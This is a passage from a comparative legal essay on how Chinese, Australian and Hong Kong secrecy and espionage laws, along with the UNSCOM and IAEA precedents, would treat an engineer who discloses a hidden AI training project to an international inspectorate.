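The basic sentence is five to ten years in prison. It rises to at least ten years or life in "especially serious" circumstances, and falls to at most five years, possibly with no time in custody, in minor ones. Article 113 allows the death penalty if the crime does extremely serious harm or its circumstances are extremely grave. The Supreme People's Court's *Interpretations of Certain Issues Regarding the Specific Laws to be Used* (2000), which took effect in January 2001, ties these sentencing bands to how secret the material is. China has three levels of secrecy, translated here as top secret, highly secret and secret.

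| Material supplied | Usual sentence |
|---|---|
| One top-secret item, or three or more highly secret items | Ten years to life |
| One highly secret item, or three or more secret items | Five to ten years |
| One or two secret items, or intelligence | Up to five years |

If the disclosure seriously damages national security and interests, the sentence is five to ten years, even for intelligence. Especially serious damage carries a sentence of ten years to life. A prosecutor could cite any sanctions that followed the report as evidence of damage.

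### Espionage and domestic leaks

Article 110, on espionage, is narrower. It punishes people who join an espionage organisation, accept a mission from such an organisation or its agent, or identify bombing targets for an enemy. The sentence is ten years to life, or three to ten years in lesser cases. Under the implementing rules, the state security authority decides which bodies are espionage organisations. The authority could in theory designate an inspectorate as one, but a government that wanted to stay in the treaty would have little reason to, since Article 111 already covers the engineer.

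Leaking state secrets can bring a longer sentence than spying. In August 2006 a court sentenced Ching Cheong, a Hong Kong reporter for Singapore's *Straits Times*, to five years for spying because he had dealt with a Taiwanese foundation that the authorities considered an intelligence front. Lu Jianhua, a sociologist who had helped him with articles, reportedly got 20 years for leaking state secrets, according to *State Secrets*, a 2007 study by the advocacy group Human Rights in China.

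Article 398 covers leaks and does not require a foreign recipient. It applies mainly to officials, though courts can also use it against others, and it covers negligence as well as intent. The maximum sentence is seven years. According to the Supreme People's Court, someone who sends a secret over the internet to a person or body abroad commits the Article 111 offence, while someone who publishes it on the internet falls under Article 398 if the case is serious. This rule makes no allowance for confidential disclosure. On paper, an engineer who posted a top-secret memorandum publicly online would face at most seven years, while one who sent it confidentially to the inspectorate would face at least ten, although prosecutors might well find another charge for the first engineer.

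A person who copies secret files but never sends them abroad can still be punished, because unlawfully obtaining state secrets is a separate offence. Tohti Tunyaz, a Uyghur doctoral student at the University of Tokyo, returned to China in 1998 to collect material for his thesis. He photocopied historical records, reportedly about 50 years old, that a library worker had given him. Human Rights in China reports that he was sentenced to five years for obtaining the records and seven for "inciting splittism", which the court combined into eleven.

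### "Intelligence" and unmarked material

Much of Article 111's breadth comes from the word "intelligence". The Supreme People's Court defined it as matters that involve the nation's security and interests and that either are not yet public or, under relevant regulations, should not be. Unpublished information therefore qualifies if it has some bearing on national interests, even if no official has marked it secret or seen it.

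Zhang Shanguang, a labour activist in Hunan, was convicted in December 1998 of supplying intelligence and sentenced to ten years in prison. He had told a Hong Kong-based reporter for Radio Free Asia about a protest and a kidnapping in his county. People in the area knew about the kidnapping, but the court held that it was intelligence because the police had not announced it. Under the 2001 interpretation, supplying intelligence falls in the lowest sentencing band, with a maximum of five years, unless it does serious harm. The interview does not appear to have done such harm, so a court following the interpretation should give no more than five years for the same conduct.

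The interpretation also requires courts to convict a person of supplying state secrets, not just intelligence, if the person supplies an unmarked item abroad and "knows, or should know" that it concerns national security and interests. The sentence for supplying a state secret depends on the secret's level, so someone has to assign a level to material that never had one.

### How the 2024 law classifies information

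The National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) defines state secrets as matters bearing on national security and interests that officials have identified through legal procedures and that only a limited group may know for a limited time. They can concern defence, diplomacy, major policy decisions, the economy, science and technology, or anything else the national secrecy administration adds, provided that a leak could harm the country's security and interests. A hidden training run could fall under at least four of these categories.

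Central and provincial bodies, and institutions they authorise, can classify information at all three levels, according to a comparison of the 2010 and 2024 texts by NPC Observer, a website on China's legislature. Cities can use the lower two. A lower body that thinks its material belongs at a level it cannot assign must first protect the material, then immediately ask for a decision. The 2024 revision also lets secrecy departments grant classification powers in special cases when the normal procedure does not work. Ross (2024), in *China Revised the State Secrets Law*, objects that this makes it harder for anyone to know in advance whether information is secret.

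Other changes point towards restraint. Officials must now follow principles of necessity and reasonableness when they define the scope of secrecy, and they may mark the secret passages in a document instead of classifying the whole document. An implementing regulation, in force since September 2024, requires bodies with classification powers to keep lists of their secret matters, according to China Justice Observer's *China Updates Regulation for State Secrets Law* (2024). An engineer's lawyer could ask whether the data centre was on such a list.

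A new article on data poses a greater risk to the engineer. Under it, data can become a state secret when combined, and institutions must guard the combined set more strictly. A chip inventory, an electricity bill and a week of training logs may each be harmless, but an inspectorate needs them in combination because together they would show the size and purpose of the project.

#### Work secrets

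Article 64 of the revised law requires state bodies to protect "work secrets", meaning information they produce or obtain in their duties that is not a state secret but would have adverse effects if leaked. The article leaves the detailed rules for later. Ross considers the term vague enough to cover ordinary business research. Geotechnopolit, in *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?*, replies that the concept has been in the civil service law since 2005, that it binds officials, not companies, and that the United States has a similar category, Controlled Unclassified Information.

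Geotechnopolit's reading of the secrecy law itself is the better one, but it gives little protection to someone who sends material abroad. A work secret is by definition information that should not be public under regulations, so it meets the second half of the Court's definition of intelligence. If it also bears on national interests, Article 111 applies. Courts have gone further. Zheng Enchong, a Shanghai lawyer, was sentenced to three years in prison in 2003 for sending material to Human Rights in China, which later wrote about the case. One item was his handwritten account of how police had deployed at a labour dispute. Human Rights in China says the court accepted it as a state secret based on a rule that dealt only with internal information.

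#### Travel limits for people with access

People in posts with access to state secrets need approval to leave the country, and the authorities must refuse if they think the trip would endanger national security or cause major losses to national interests. NPC Observer's comparison shows that the 2010 law already required this, although Ross presents it as new. The revision added a limit on travel during the cooling-off period after someone leaves such a post. The duty of secrecy continues after that period ends.

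### Certification after an arrest

Investigators and courts that need to know whether something is a state secret, and at what level, ask the national secrecy administration or a provincial secrecy bureau. The National People's Congress' *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) extends this procedure to whether information is intelligence and what harm its disclosure caused. Chinese judges therefore receive a certificate from another arm of the state on the most important element of the offence, whereas in an American trial the jury decides whether information relates to the national defence.

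Sometimes the certificate only confirms an existing classification. Its more troubling use is to declare that unmarked material was secret all along. Until 2014 the rules explicitly allowed officials to classify information after it had got out, if the disclosure had one of eight listed consequences. These included harming China's political or economic interests in dealings with foreign countries and weakening its economic and technological strength. Disclosing evidence of a secret AI programme could easily do both.

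A 2014 regulation replaced those rules, and the defence can now argue that the material was not a state secret when the engineer sent it, because no one had classified it and the law defines a state secret as something officials have identified through legal procedures. This is a sound reading of the secrecy law, but the Supreme People's Court's rule on unmarked items does not depend on any earlier classification. Even if the defence won this point, the logs could still count as intelligence.

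Challenging a certificate is difficult. Human Rights in China found in 2007 that the law at the time provided no way to appeal against a classification. The 2024 law requires secrecy departments to have improper classifications corrected, but the same departments write the certificates. It also puts all secrecy work under the leadership of the Communist Party, and in the test case the Party's leaders would presumably have approved the hidden project.

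### What the Counterespionage Law added

The 2023 revision of the Counterespionage Law added "any other document, data, material or article related to national security or interests" to the state secrets and intelligence the law already protected. Article 4 covers cases in which an overseas body that is not a spy agency obtains any of this material, or in which someone in China provides it "in collusion" with such a body.

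This did not change Article 111, which still requires a state secret or intelligence. Because the Court defines intelligence so broadly, the new words probably make little difference to who can be sentenced to years in prison. They matter more for what state security officers can do short of prosecution. Officers can impose a fine or up to fifteen days' detention for conduct that is not a crime. They can also inspect devices, search premises, demand documents and question a person for up to 24 hours, and anyone questioned about espionage may not refuse to answer.

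This law requires "collusion", so it probably would not cover a single unprompted letter from the engineer, and neither would Russia's article on confidential cooperation. Article 111 does not require collusion, so the engineer could still face the more serious charge.

The law also requires citizens, including a whistleblower's colleagues, to report espionage when they discover it, and the state rewards those who do. An international scheme that paid AI whistleblowers would therefore compete with state rewards for reporting them. The Ministry of State Security can stop a citizen from leaving the country if it thinks the person may harm national security once abroad, even if it does not suspect an offence.

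### Shi Tao, Xue Feng and Gao Yu

Three well-known cases show how little the recipient matters. None of the material was military, and none of it went to a foreign government.

Shi Tao was a journalist at a business newspaper in Changsha. In April 2004 an editor told the staff about a Party document that warned of unrest around the fifteenth anniversary of the Tiananmen crackdown. Shi took notes and emailed them that night to a Chinese-language website in New York. Yahoo's Hong Kong subsidiary supplied information that linked him to the email account, and the secrecy authorities certified the document as top secret. In April 2005 a court sentenced him to ten years for illegally providing state secrets abroad. The certification largely determined the sentence, because ten years is the minimum for a top-secret item.

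Xue Feng, a Chinese-born American geologist, helped his employer at the time, the energy consultancy IHS, buy a database with the locations of more than 30,000 Chinese oil and gas wells. State security officers detained him in November 2007. In July 2010 a Beijing court sentenced him to eight years for gathering intelligence and illegally supplying state secrets. Xue said he had believed the data was commercially available, and his supporters said officials had classified it only after the sale. Of the three cases, his is the closest to variant B because the evidence was a technical database of the kind that companies elsewhere trade openly, but unlike in variant B, Xue's employer paid for the data.

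Gao Yu, a journalist in her seventies, was accused of sending an overseas Chinese publisher a copy of Document No. 9, a Party circular against constitutional democracy, press freedom and other "Western" ideas. State television broadcast her confession. She later retracted it, saying she had confessed to protect her son. The publisher denied that she was the source, and summaries of the circular had already appeared on official websites. In April 2015 a Beijing court sentenced her to seven years in prison for illegally providing state secrets abroad. An appeal court cut the sentence to five years that November, and the authorities let her serve it outside prison on medical grounds.

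Sentences for officials can be much heavier. In 1999 Fan Baolin, a state security officer in Shaanxi, obtained six top-secret documents about Beijing's refusal to let exiled democracy activists come home, and sent them to an exile group founded in Paris. A court sentenced him to life in February 2001, according to Dui Hua, an organisation that tracks Chinese prisoners. He acted out of sympathy for the exiles, but this does not seem to have reduced his sentence. Death sentences tend to be for paid spying on a larger scale. In 2016 state media reported that Huang Yu, a technician who had worked at a cryptography institute, had been sentenced to death for selling some 150,000 documents to a foreign spy agency.

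### People who dealt with the United Nations

There does not seem to be a well-documented case in which a Chinese court used Article 111 to convict someone for sending information to a UN body, but the authorities have punished people in other ways for contact with UN bodies.

Cao Shunli campaigned for ordinary citizens to have a say in China's human rights report to the UN Human Rights Council. The Foreign Ministry reportedly told the campaigners that information about how it drafted the report was a state secret. In September 2013 officers stopped her at Beijing airport on her way to a training course in Geneva on the UN's human rights system. Police formally arrested her for "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", a public-order offence. She became gravely ill in detention and died in March 2014 without a trial. Her family and lawyers said she was denied proper treatment in detention.

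Jiang Tianyong, a disbarred human rights lawyer, came closer to being prosecuted for a secrets offence. He met Philip Alston, the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, in Beijing in August 2016 and disappeared that November. State media then reported that police suspected him of holding secret documents and illegally supplying state secrets abroad. By his trial in 2017, the charge was inciting subversion of state power, and the court sentenced him to two years in prison.

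Neither case establishes that the engineer may lawfully disclose information to a UN body. Activists who go to Geneva mostly report abuses that the victims themselves can describe, which makes a secrets charge awkward. The location of a hidden data centre is much easier to call a secret. The cases also suggest that the authorities would have other charges available if the secrecy bureau were to decline to certify the evidence as secret.

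### Passports and AI researchers

China has so far dealt with the risk of AI leaks mainly by keeping people in the country. In March 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials were warning leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers not to travel to the United States, partly because they might reveal sensitive information there. Around the same time DeepSeek, which makes a prominent family of Chinese models, restricted its employees' travel. It was unclear whether the company or the state had ordered this, according to The Decoder's *China's Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns*.

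The state's role was clearer by May 2026. *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that people doing advanced AI work at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to go abroad. Academics and managers of state enterprises were used to such limits, but staff at private technology firms were not. Nobody outside seemed to know whether the limits depended on rank or role. In April, officials had ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company with Chinese origins, and barred Manus's co-founders from leaving China.

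The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reports that companies asked researchers to hand in their passports because their work could expose them to information that might be a state or commercial secret. An employee who surrendered a passport for that reason would struggle to convince a court that they had no reason to think the training logs concerned national security. The practice therefore helps prosecutors prove that an employee "should have known", even if no one has classified the files.

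New exit rules followed on 15 September. Citizens who commit offences abroad that endanger national security can be barred from leaving again for six months to three years after they return, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security or tech export* (2026). The text published by Sinocism, a newsletter on China, sets no such time limit on exit bans for people who break technology export rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Weekly Brief* (2026) notes that authorities can base decisions about conduct abroad on checks by Chinese embassies.

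Song and Guan, of the law firm Han Kun, read the technology clause as requiring an actual violation and not allowing anyone to be kept in the country just because of their job or employer. That is a fair reading of the clause, but the informal practice that Bloomberg reported seems to depend on a person's job and employer. The political scientist Chong Ja Ian told AFP that outsiders will learn how broadly China applies the rules only from actual cases (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026).

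Two weeks later, on 28 September, Bloomberg reported that the limits now also cover spouses and children of certain executives in AI and chip companies, who need permission even for short trips, and that officials plan to add more people to the list. This weakens the proposals for asylum. An engineer at a leading laboratory may be unable to leave before reporting, and one who gets out may have to leave behind the relatives Scher's extended asylum is meant to protect.

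### The engineer's position under Chinese law

**Variant A** is a crime under Article 111, and a court would hardly consider the inspectorate's status. The sentence depends mostly on the memorandum's classification level. Supplying one top-secret document means at least ten years, as in Shi Tao's case, and Fan Baolin's life sentence shows that an official who supplies several can expect a heavier sentence. The death penalty is legally possible but seems unlikely for a single memorandum that the official did not sell. The official could argue that the treaty made the report lawful, because the article punishes only those who provide secrets *illegally*. However, Chinese secrecy law allows institutions to provide secrets to foreign bodies under state rules, but gives individual employees no such right. Mainland law has no public-interest defence, although Hong Kong's has a narrow one.

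The employee in **variant B** is much worse off than in the United States or Britain, where the lack of a classification could decide the case. If the secrecy bureau certifies the logs as state secrets, the sentence depends on the secrecy level it assigns. If it does not, they very probably count as intelligence, and the maximum sentence is five years unless the court finds serious harm. If prosecutors doubt that the logs are intelligence, they could turn to the offence of supplying trade secrets to any overseas body, which a 2021 amendment added to the Criminal Law. It carries up to five years, or more in serious cases. Unlike its American and British counterparts, this offence requires no link to a foreign government.

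In **variant C**, a cleared official is again no better off than in variant A. An uncleared employee would most likely be charged with supplying intelligence, because the address is unpublished and matters to the state. Handing over no documents is no defence, since Zhang Shanguang went to prison for giving an interview. This employee has the best chance of a sentence in the lowest band, but a court that blamed the tip for an international crisis could impose a much longer one. The trial would almost certainly be closed, and investigators could deny the employee access to a lawyer for months beforehand.

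## Does an international inspectorate count as a foreign power?

The inspectorate's status hardly matters under laws that cover disclosure to any unauthorised person or to anyone abroad, such as section 793 in the United States and Article 111 in China. It matters most where a law covers only states and the bodies that act for them, as Britain's National Security Act 2023 does, because the engineer can argue that the inspectorate is not foreign.

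Russia, Australia and Hong Kong add international organisations to the list. Under the Australian and Hong Kong texts, however, naming these organisations does not by itself make every report to one a crime.

### Australia's "foreign principal"

Australia's *National Security Legislation Amendment (Espionage and Foreign Interference) Act 2018*, which rewrote the country's espionage offences, defines a foreign principal to include foreign governments, foreign political organisations, terrorist organisations and any "public international organisation". The last term broadly means a body whose members are two or more countries or their governments. An AI inspectorate would meet this definition as soon as it was established, and there is no exception for bodies that Australia has joined.

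Parliament seems to have considered the United Nations when it passed the Act, which punishes military-style training with a foreign government but exempts people performing an official duty for the UN. Parliament put no such exemption in the Act's espionage offences.

Each of the main offences requires that the information has reached, or will reach, a foreign principal. The offences differ in what they protect and in what prosecutors must prove about harm.

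| Section | Information | State of mind about harm | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91.1(1) | Classified secret or top secret, or concerning national security | Intends to prejudice Australia's national security or advantage another country's | Life |
| 91.1(2) | The same | Reckless about either result | 25 years |
| 91.2(1) | Any | Intends to prejudice Australia's national security | 25 years |
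| 91.2(2) | Any | Reckless about prejudice | 20 years |
| 91.3 | Classified secret or top secret | None, if the main purpose is to get it to a foreign principal | 20 years |

For offences that carry less than life imprisonment, the maximum penalty rises by one step if the person holds a clearance at secret level or above, or deals with five or more classified records. "National security" includes the country's political, military and economic relations with other countries, so evidence of cheating on a treaty would almost certainly concern national security.

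The offences punish anyone who "deals" with information, which includes copying it, keeping it, receiving it or passing on only its substance. They therefore cover a tip without documents and, on paper, an inspector who receives the information. The Australian Parliament's *National Security Legislation Amendment (Espionage and Foreign Interference) Bill 2017 Explanatory Memorandum* (2017) states that the offences are meant to cover the foreign principal that receives the information as well as the person who discloses it. Immunity would probably protect the inspector. A separate offence, with a maximum penalty of fifteen years in prison, covers people who solicit espionage on behalf of a foreign principal, and an inspectorate that asked Australian officials for secret files would come close to committing it.

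The definition of "prejudice" helps the engineer a little. Embarrassment alone does not count, and according to the memorandum, the harm must be more than minor or trivial, though it need not be serious. Exposure as a treaty violator is embarrassing, but sanctions or the loss of an ally's cooperation would go well beyond embarrassment.

The other definition says that conduct does not "advantage" a foreign country's security if it advantages Australia's security to an equivalent extent. An engineer could argue that the AI treaty protects all its parties from the same danger, so enforcing it helps Australia as much as any other party. Prosecutors would answer that Australia loses a capability because of the report and that other countries learn about it. The engineer's argument is stronger when the report contains less beyond the violation itself.

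The recklessness test gives the engineer a stronger argument. Under the Criminal Code, a person is reckless about a result if they know of a substantial risk that it will occur and taking that risk is unjustifiable in the circumstances they know of. Whether it was unjustifiable is a question of fact, so a jury might hear why the engineer thought the violation had to be disclosed. American judges generally keep such evidence from juries. The argument is weaker if prosecutors can prove that the engineer knew the harm would follow, because knowledge also satisfies the test. It does not help under section 91.3, which has no harm element.

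The Act also provides a defence to all the offences in the table for people who deal with information in accordance with an agreement to which Australia is a party and "which allows for the exchange of information". Britain gives a comparable defence to people accused of helping a foreign intelligence service, but not to those accused under section 1. The memorandum explains the Australian defence in terms of departments that share material with their foreign counterparts, and says that "agreement" covers informal arrangements as well as treaties. An AI treaty might well meet the requirement if it let the inspectorate take evidence from individuals, but it would not if it only obliged governments to file declarations.

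Without that defence, the official in variant A is at serious risk of conviction under section 91.3. The memorandum is classified, the official copied it to send to a foreign principal, and the section requires little more. The maximum sentence is 25 years if the official holds a secret-level clearance. The employee in variant B and the person who sends a tip in variant C would more likely face the recklessness offences, and would have a real chance of persuading a jury that the risk was justifiable. Australia's trade secrets offence should not apply to either of them, because it requires a link to a foreign *government* principal, and an inspectorate run by many states is not one.

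### The UN objection and the 2026 review

Critics raised the problem before the law passed. Kaye, Ní Aoláin and Forst (2018), three UN special rapporteurs, told the parliamentary committee examining the bill that its definition of national security was too broad and that the espionage offences did not require a direct link between a disclosure and a threat. Amnesty International warned that human rights groups might commit a crime under section 91.2 by sharing information with UN bodies. Australian Lawyers for Human Rights took up the point in *Problems remaining with the Esp FI Bill*, adding that the defence for material already in the public domain would not protect private communications to the UN.

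According to ALHR, the committee feared that spies would work through UN bodies if the law exempted those bodies. ALHR replied that foreign businesses, which the definition leaves out, were a much more likely cover. The committee's fear had some basis, as the Iraqi inspections of the 1990s show. But exempting a UN body would not necessarily have protected a spy on its staff, since the offences also cover disclosure to anyone acting on behalf of a foreign government.

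The question came up again in 2025, when the Independent National Security Legislation Monitor (INSLM), Jake Blight, began a review of the 2018 offences. The INSLM's *Issues Paper* (2025) asked whether "foreign principal" was clear and had the right scope. Supporters of the law wanted it kept and refined, and The Strategist's *2018 offences should be retained in a new age of espionage* (2025) argued that Australia faced its most hostile environment since the Second World War.

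The Attorney-General tabled Blight's report on 23 July 2026. According to INSLM's official summary, *Espionage, Foreign Interference and Related Offences* (2026), the report makes 20 recommendations, including redefining national security and limiting espionage offences to the most serious conduct. Neither the summary nor the accompanying press release, INSLM's *Call for stronger laws on transnational repression*, lists a proposal to remove international organisations from the definition of foreign principal.

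In an interview with LSJ Online, a magazine for lawyers, Blight pointed out that the recklessness offence in section 91.2 requires only dealing with information, the information reaching a foreign principal, and recklessness about harm. Information reaches a foreign principal whenever someone posts it on the internet. He called a 20-year sentence on that basis unreasonable and said the law should make clear that espionage is "covert action for a foreign government". He also wants to stop classification stamps from defining the crime, because tens of thousands of officials can apply one without recording their reasons.

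If Parliament followed that description of espionage closely, an engineer who wrote to an inspectorate unprompted would probably fall outside the offence. Dropping the stamp would help the official in variant A, since prosecutors would have to prove something about harm, though Blight accepts that a stamp can be evidence of recklessness. His protection for journalism and academic publication would not cover a confidential report. He also proposes a higher penalty for serious federal crimes committed on behalf of a foreign principal or at its direction. If the definition of a foreign principal stayed as it is, an engineer who copied more files at the inspectorate's request might face that higher penalty.

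The Australian government said it would "carefully consider" the report, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *Australian government plans harsher foreign interference laws* (2026). The site, which opposes the laws, counted two convictions under them so far. In one, Di Sanh Duong, who had arranged a photo opportunity with a minister, was convicted of foreign interference. Two convictions give little idea of how Australian courts would treat a report to a treaty body.

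### Hong Kong's "external force"

Hong Kong's Safeguarding National Security Ordinance, which took effect on 23 March 2024, defines an "external force" to include foreign governments, political parties and politically motivated organisations abroad, and "an international organization". The resemblance to Australia's definition is probably deliberate, since the government's consultation paper cited British, Australian and Singaporean laws on foreign interference.

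| Offence | Where the external force comes in | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | The information is meant for its use, for a purpose that endangers national security | 20 years |
| Publishing false statements | The person colludes with it | 10 years |
| Joining, supporting or taking benefits from an external intelligence organisation | It set up the organisation | 14 years |
| External interference | The person collaborates with it and uses improper means | 14 years |
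| Sabotage of public infrastructure | Collusion with it raises the maximum from 20 years | Life |
| Sedition | Collusion with it raises the maximum from seven years | 10 years |

The espionage offence requires both an intent to endanger national security and a recipient whose purpose endangers it. An engineer could argue that a body enforcing a treaty that applies to China has no such purpose. The interference offence covers attempts to influence how the Chinese or Hong Kong authorities make policy, and a report of cheating is such an attempt. But the offence also requires improper means, such as threats or a material misrepresentation, and an accurate report involves neither.

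These limits may not help the engineer much, because prosecutors in Hong Kong can bring other charges. The ordinance punishes the unlawful disclosure of state secrets to anyone, subject to a narrow public-interest defence. The national security law that Beijing imposed in 2020 also covers supplying state secrets or intelligence to anyone abroad, much as Article 111 does on the mainland, and carries a sentence of up to life. That law can apply whether or not the inspectorate is an "external force".

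### The argument that an inspectorate is not foreign

A defence lawyer in a country whose statute names only foreign powers could reason as follows.

1. A recipient is foreign only if it stands outside the state whose secret it receives.
2. The state belongs to the inspectorate. It helped to found it, pays towards it and votes on its budget.
3. By ratifying the treaty, the state agreed that the inspectorate may find out whether it complies.
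4. The engineer's report tells the inspectorate only whether the state complies.
5. The report therefore gives an outsider nothing that the state has not already agreed to give.

A state's membership of an international inspectorate does not settle whether the inspectorate is a foreign power, because a state can belong to an organisation that is legally separate from it. In 1949 the International Court of Justice advised that the United Nations is a legal person separate from its members and can bring its own claims. A treaty inspectorate would probably have the same independence, since an inspectorate that lacked it would be of little use.

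The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which is open to challenge because governments consent to inspection under set procedures. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, lets a state under a challenge inspection shroud sensitive equipment and remove sensitive papers. A government could say that it agreed to visits on these terms and never to its staff writing to inspectors. The engineer can reasonably reply that these procedures protect legitimate secrets during an inspection, whereas a state that hides the whole site has prevented any inspection. That reply justifies disclosing that the data centre exists, but not disclosing everything in its files.

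The fourth premise depends on what the engineer chooses to disclose. An address and an estimate of computing power satisfy it, but a memorandum that also names an intelligence source does not.

Even a sound argument that an inspectorate is not a foreign power cannot override a statute that names international organisations, as Australia's and Russia's do, but it could help to resolve vague wording. Canada's secrets law, for instance, counts "a group or association of foreign powers" as a foreign entity. An inspectorate is an association of states, but Canada would be one of them, and a judge could reasonably hold that Parliament meant foreign powers acting together without Canada.

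### Where the argument comes under strain

The inspector who receives the engineer's report may be on loan from a rival state. The IAEA's statute forbids staff to take instructions from any government, and the agency's agreements let a state object to particular inspectors. Iran used that power in 2023 to bar several of the agency's most experienced inspectors. A government that has accepted an inspector has a weak case for calling that person an enemy agent. But an inspector who still reports to a ministry at home acts for that ministry, regardless of the treaty. At trial, the court should ask whether the engineer knew this or had good reason to suspect it.

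The sharing of findings with all the member states is a harder problem. Under the Australian Act, making information available includes giving it to an intermediary for the intended recipient. An engineer who gives the inspectorate evidence, wanting the member states to read it, has therefore arguably supplied it to them. The inspectorate could reduce the problem by circulating its conclusion and withholding the logs and site plans. The members would then learn that the state had cheated but not how to copy or attack the project.

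If the home state has withdrawn from the treaty, the second and third premises fail from the date the withdrawal takes effect. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, withdrawal does not normally cancel obligations that arose earlier, so the state is still responsible for any cheating while it was a party. The inspectorate therefore has a reason to want the evidence, but the rule helps the engineer much less. Australia's defence, for example, refers in the present tense to an agreement to which the country "is party".

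The last hard case concerns purpose. One engineer writes to the inspectorate because the treaty provides for an explanation, an inspection and, if necessary, agreed sanctions, a process the home state accepted when it ratified. Another writes in the hope that a rival state will bomb or sabotage the site. The second engineer wants to help the rival, even if the inspectorate is treated as a domestic body. Most people would probably have mixed hopes. Under Australian law, as in England, foresight can also count as intention. An engineer who expects a particular government to use force would therefore be unwise to assume that writing only to the inspectorate is enough to avoid liability.

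### UNSCOM and American intelligence

Governments that accuse inspectors of spying have sometimes been right. The UN Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) in 1991 to oversee the destruction of Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Governments lent it most of its experts and continued to pay them. Iraq repeatedly accused the American experts of spying and expelled them in late 1997.

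In early 1999 the *Washington Post* and other newspapers reported that Iraq's accusations of spying had some basis. Since 1996 UNSCOM inspectors had carried radio scanners to learn how Iraqi security units moved material to hide it from them. UNSCOM's leaders knew about this operation, but the United States later took over much of it. American technicians had also hidden antennas in the relay equipment for UNSCOM's remote cameras and used them to intercept Iraqi military communications. According to the *Post*, UNSCOM did not know about the antennas. American and British aircraft had bombed Iraq in December 1998, and their targets included the security organisations that the eavesdropping had provided information about.

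American officials replied that they had been helping UNSCOM to find weapons. This explanation had some basis, because the units that protected Saddam Hussein also hid things from inspectors, so eavesdropping on them would reveal information about both activities. Richard Butler, who led UNSCOM at the time, denied that he had let any state use it for spying. But his predecessor, Rolf Ekéus, said in 2002 that the United States and other countries had tried to steer inspections towards their own interests, such as Saddam's movements.

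The affair weakens the second premise of the defence lawyer's argument more than any legal text does. UNSCOM belonged to the UN, of which Iraq was a founding member, yet one state still used part of it to eavesdrop for its own purposes. This does not mean that everyone who spoke to UNSCOM was spying for Washington. Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the former head of his weapons programmes, fled to Jordan in August 1995 and described those programmes to Ekéus. He also talked to the CIA. He went home the following February after being promised a pardon and was killed within days. A court would have had great difficulty separating his report to the inspectors from his help to a foreign power, and an engineer who wants to keep the two apart should speak only to the inspectorate.

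The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC in December 1999. UNMOVIC's inspectors were UN employees, and its head, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but would not give them information in return. An AI inspectorate could adopt both rules, which would make it harder to prosecute an informant under laws that cover only dealings with foreign powers and those who act for them.

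### Iran and the IAEA since 2025

The Iranian case is more contested. Iran has belonged to the IAEA since 1958 and has a safeguards agreement with it. On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found that Iran was not complying with that agreement. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites and scientists the next day, and the United States bombed three sites on 22 June.

Iranian officials accused Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, of preparing the ground for the attack with a biased report. They also said that Israeli documents obtained by their intelligence services showed the agency passing confidential material to Israel. *Kayhan*, a hardline newspaper, wrote that Grossi should be tried and executed as an Israeli spy. On 25 June parliament voted to suspend cooperation with the agency, and President Masoud Pezeshkian put the law into force on 2 July. The law bars inspections without the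 approval of the Supreme National Security Council until Iran considers its facilities and scientists safe. The agency withdrew its remaining inspectors on 4 July, and some returned in August. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections, but Iran declared the agreement over in November after another critical vote by the board.

Iran's complaint has some basis. The agency's investigation of undeclared sites drew partly on intelligence from Israel, which had stolen Iran's nuclear archive in 2018. The agency's confidential reports on Iran often reach the press within hours, so anything it tells its board is effectively available to Iran's enemies. Grossi also declined to condemn the attacks as firmly as Iran wanted.

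Grossi denied working for anyone and said that the agency's findings could not justify a war. During the fighting he repeated that inspectors had found no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb, which did not help Israel's case. Iran has not shown convincingly that the agency gave Israel its targets. Israel did not need the agency to find the main ones, because an Iranian opposition group had exposed Natanz in 2002 and the American, British and French governments had announced the existence of Fordow in 2009. The public evidence makes it credible that the agency leaks, but does not prove that it spies.

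The difference might not matter to an Iranian who wanted to report a hidden site. In October 2025 Iran adopted a harsher espionage law that provides for the death penalty for intelligence work on behalf of Israel, the United States and other states or groups it considers hostile. Iran is unlikely to count the IAEA among them while it remains a member of the agency. But Iranian officials say publicly that the agency works for Israel, and a prosecutor would only have to repeat that claim in court to treat a report to the IAEA as work for Israel.

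## Can a treaty violation be a state secret?

Even if a court treats the inspectorate as a foreign power, the engineer can argue that the law should not protect the secrecy of a government's own treaty breach. Such a breach is an illegal secret, meaning a fact kept secret by a state that itself violates a law or treaty. Most secrecy statutes do not mention illegal secrets, but German law does. Its rule on hidden arms is easiest to understand with the treason trials of the 1920s as background.

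### The rearmament trials

The Treaty of Versailles, which Germany accepted in 1919 after losing the First World War, limited its army to 100,000 men and banned an air force and paramilitary organisations. The army soon began to evade these limits, sometimes with the cabinet's knowledge and sometimes without it. Pacifist journalists reported this, and prosecutors charged some of them with treason. *Law, Foreign Policy, and the Question of Anti-Republicanism* (Tscheu, 2026) reconstructs four of the trials from court and ministry files.

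Prosecutors relied on two laws from before the war. Section 92 of the criminal code covered people who published news although they knew that "the good of the Reich" required keeping it secret from other governments. The Espionage Act of 1914 protected military secrets.

| Year | Defendants | What they reported | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1922 | Felix Fechenbach | Paramilitary groups, to a news agency with headquarters in London | Five years |
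| 1923 | Walter Oehme | Nationalist recruitment and a secret meeting on border defence | One year |
| 1928 | Friedrich Küster and Berthold Jacob | Temporary soldiers above the treaty limit | Nine months each, in a fortress |
| 1931 | Carl von Ossietzky and Walter Kreiser | Disguised military air units | Eighteen months each |

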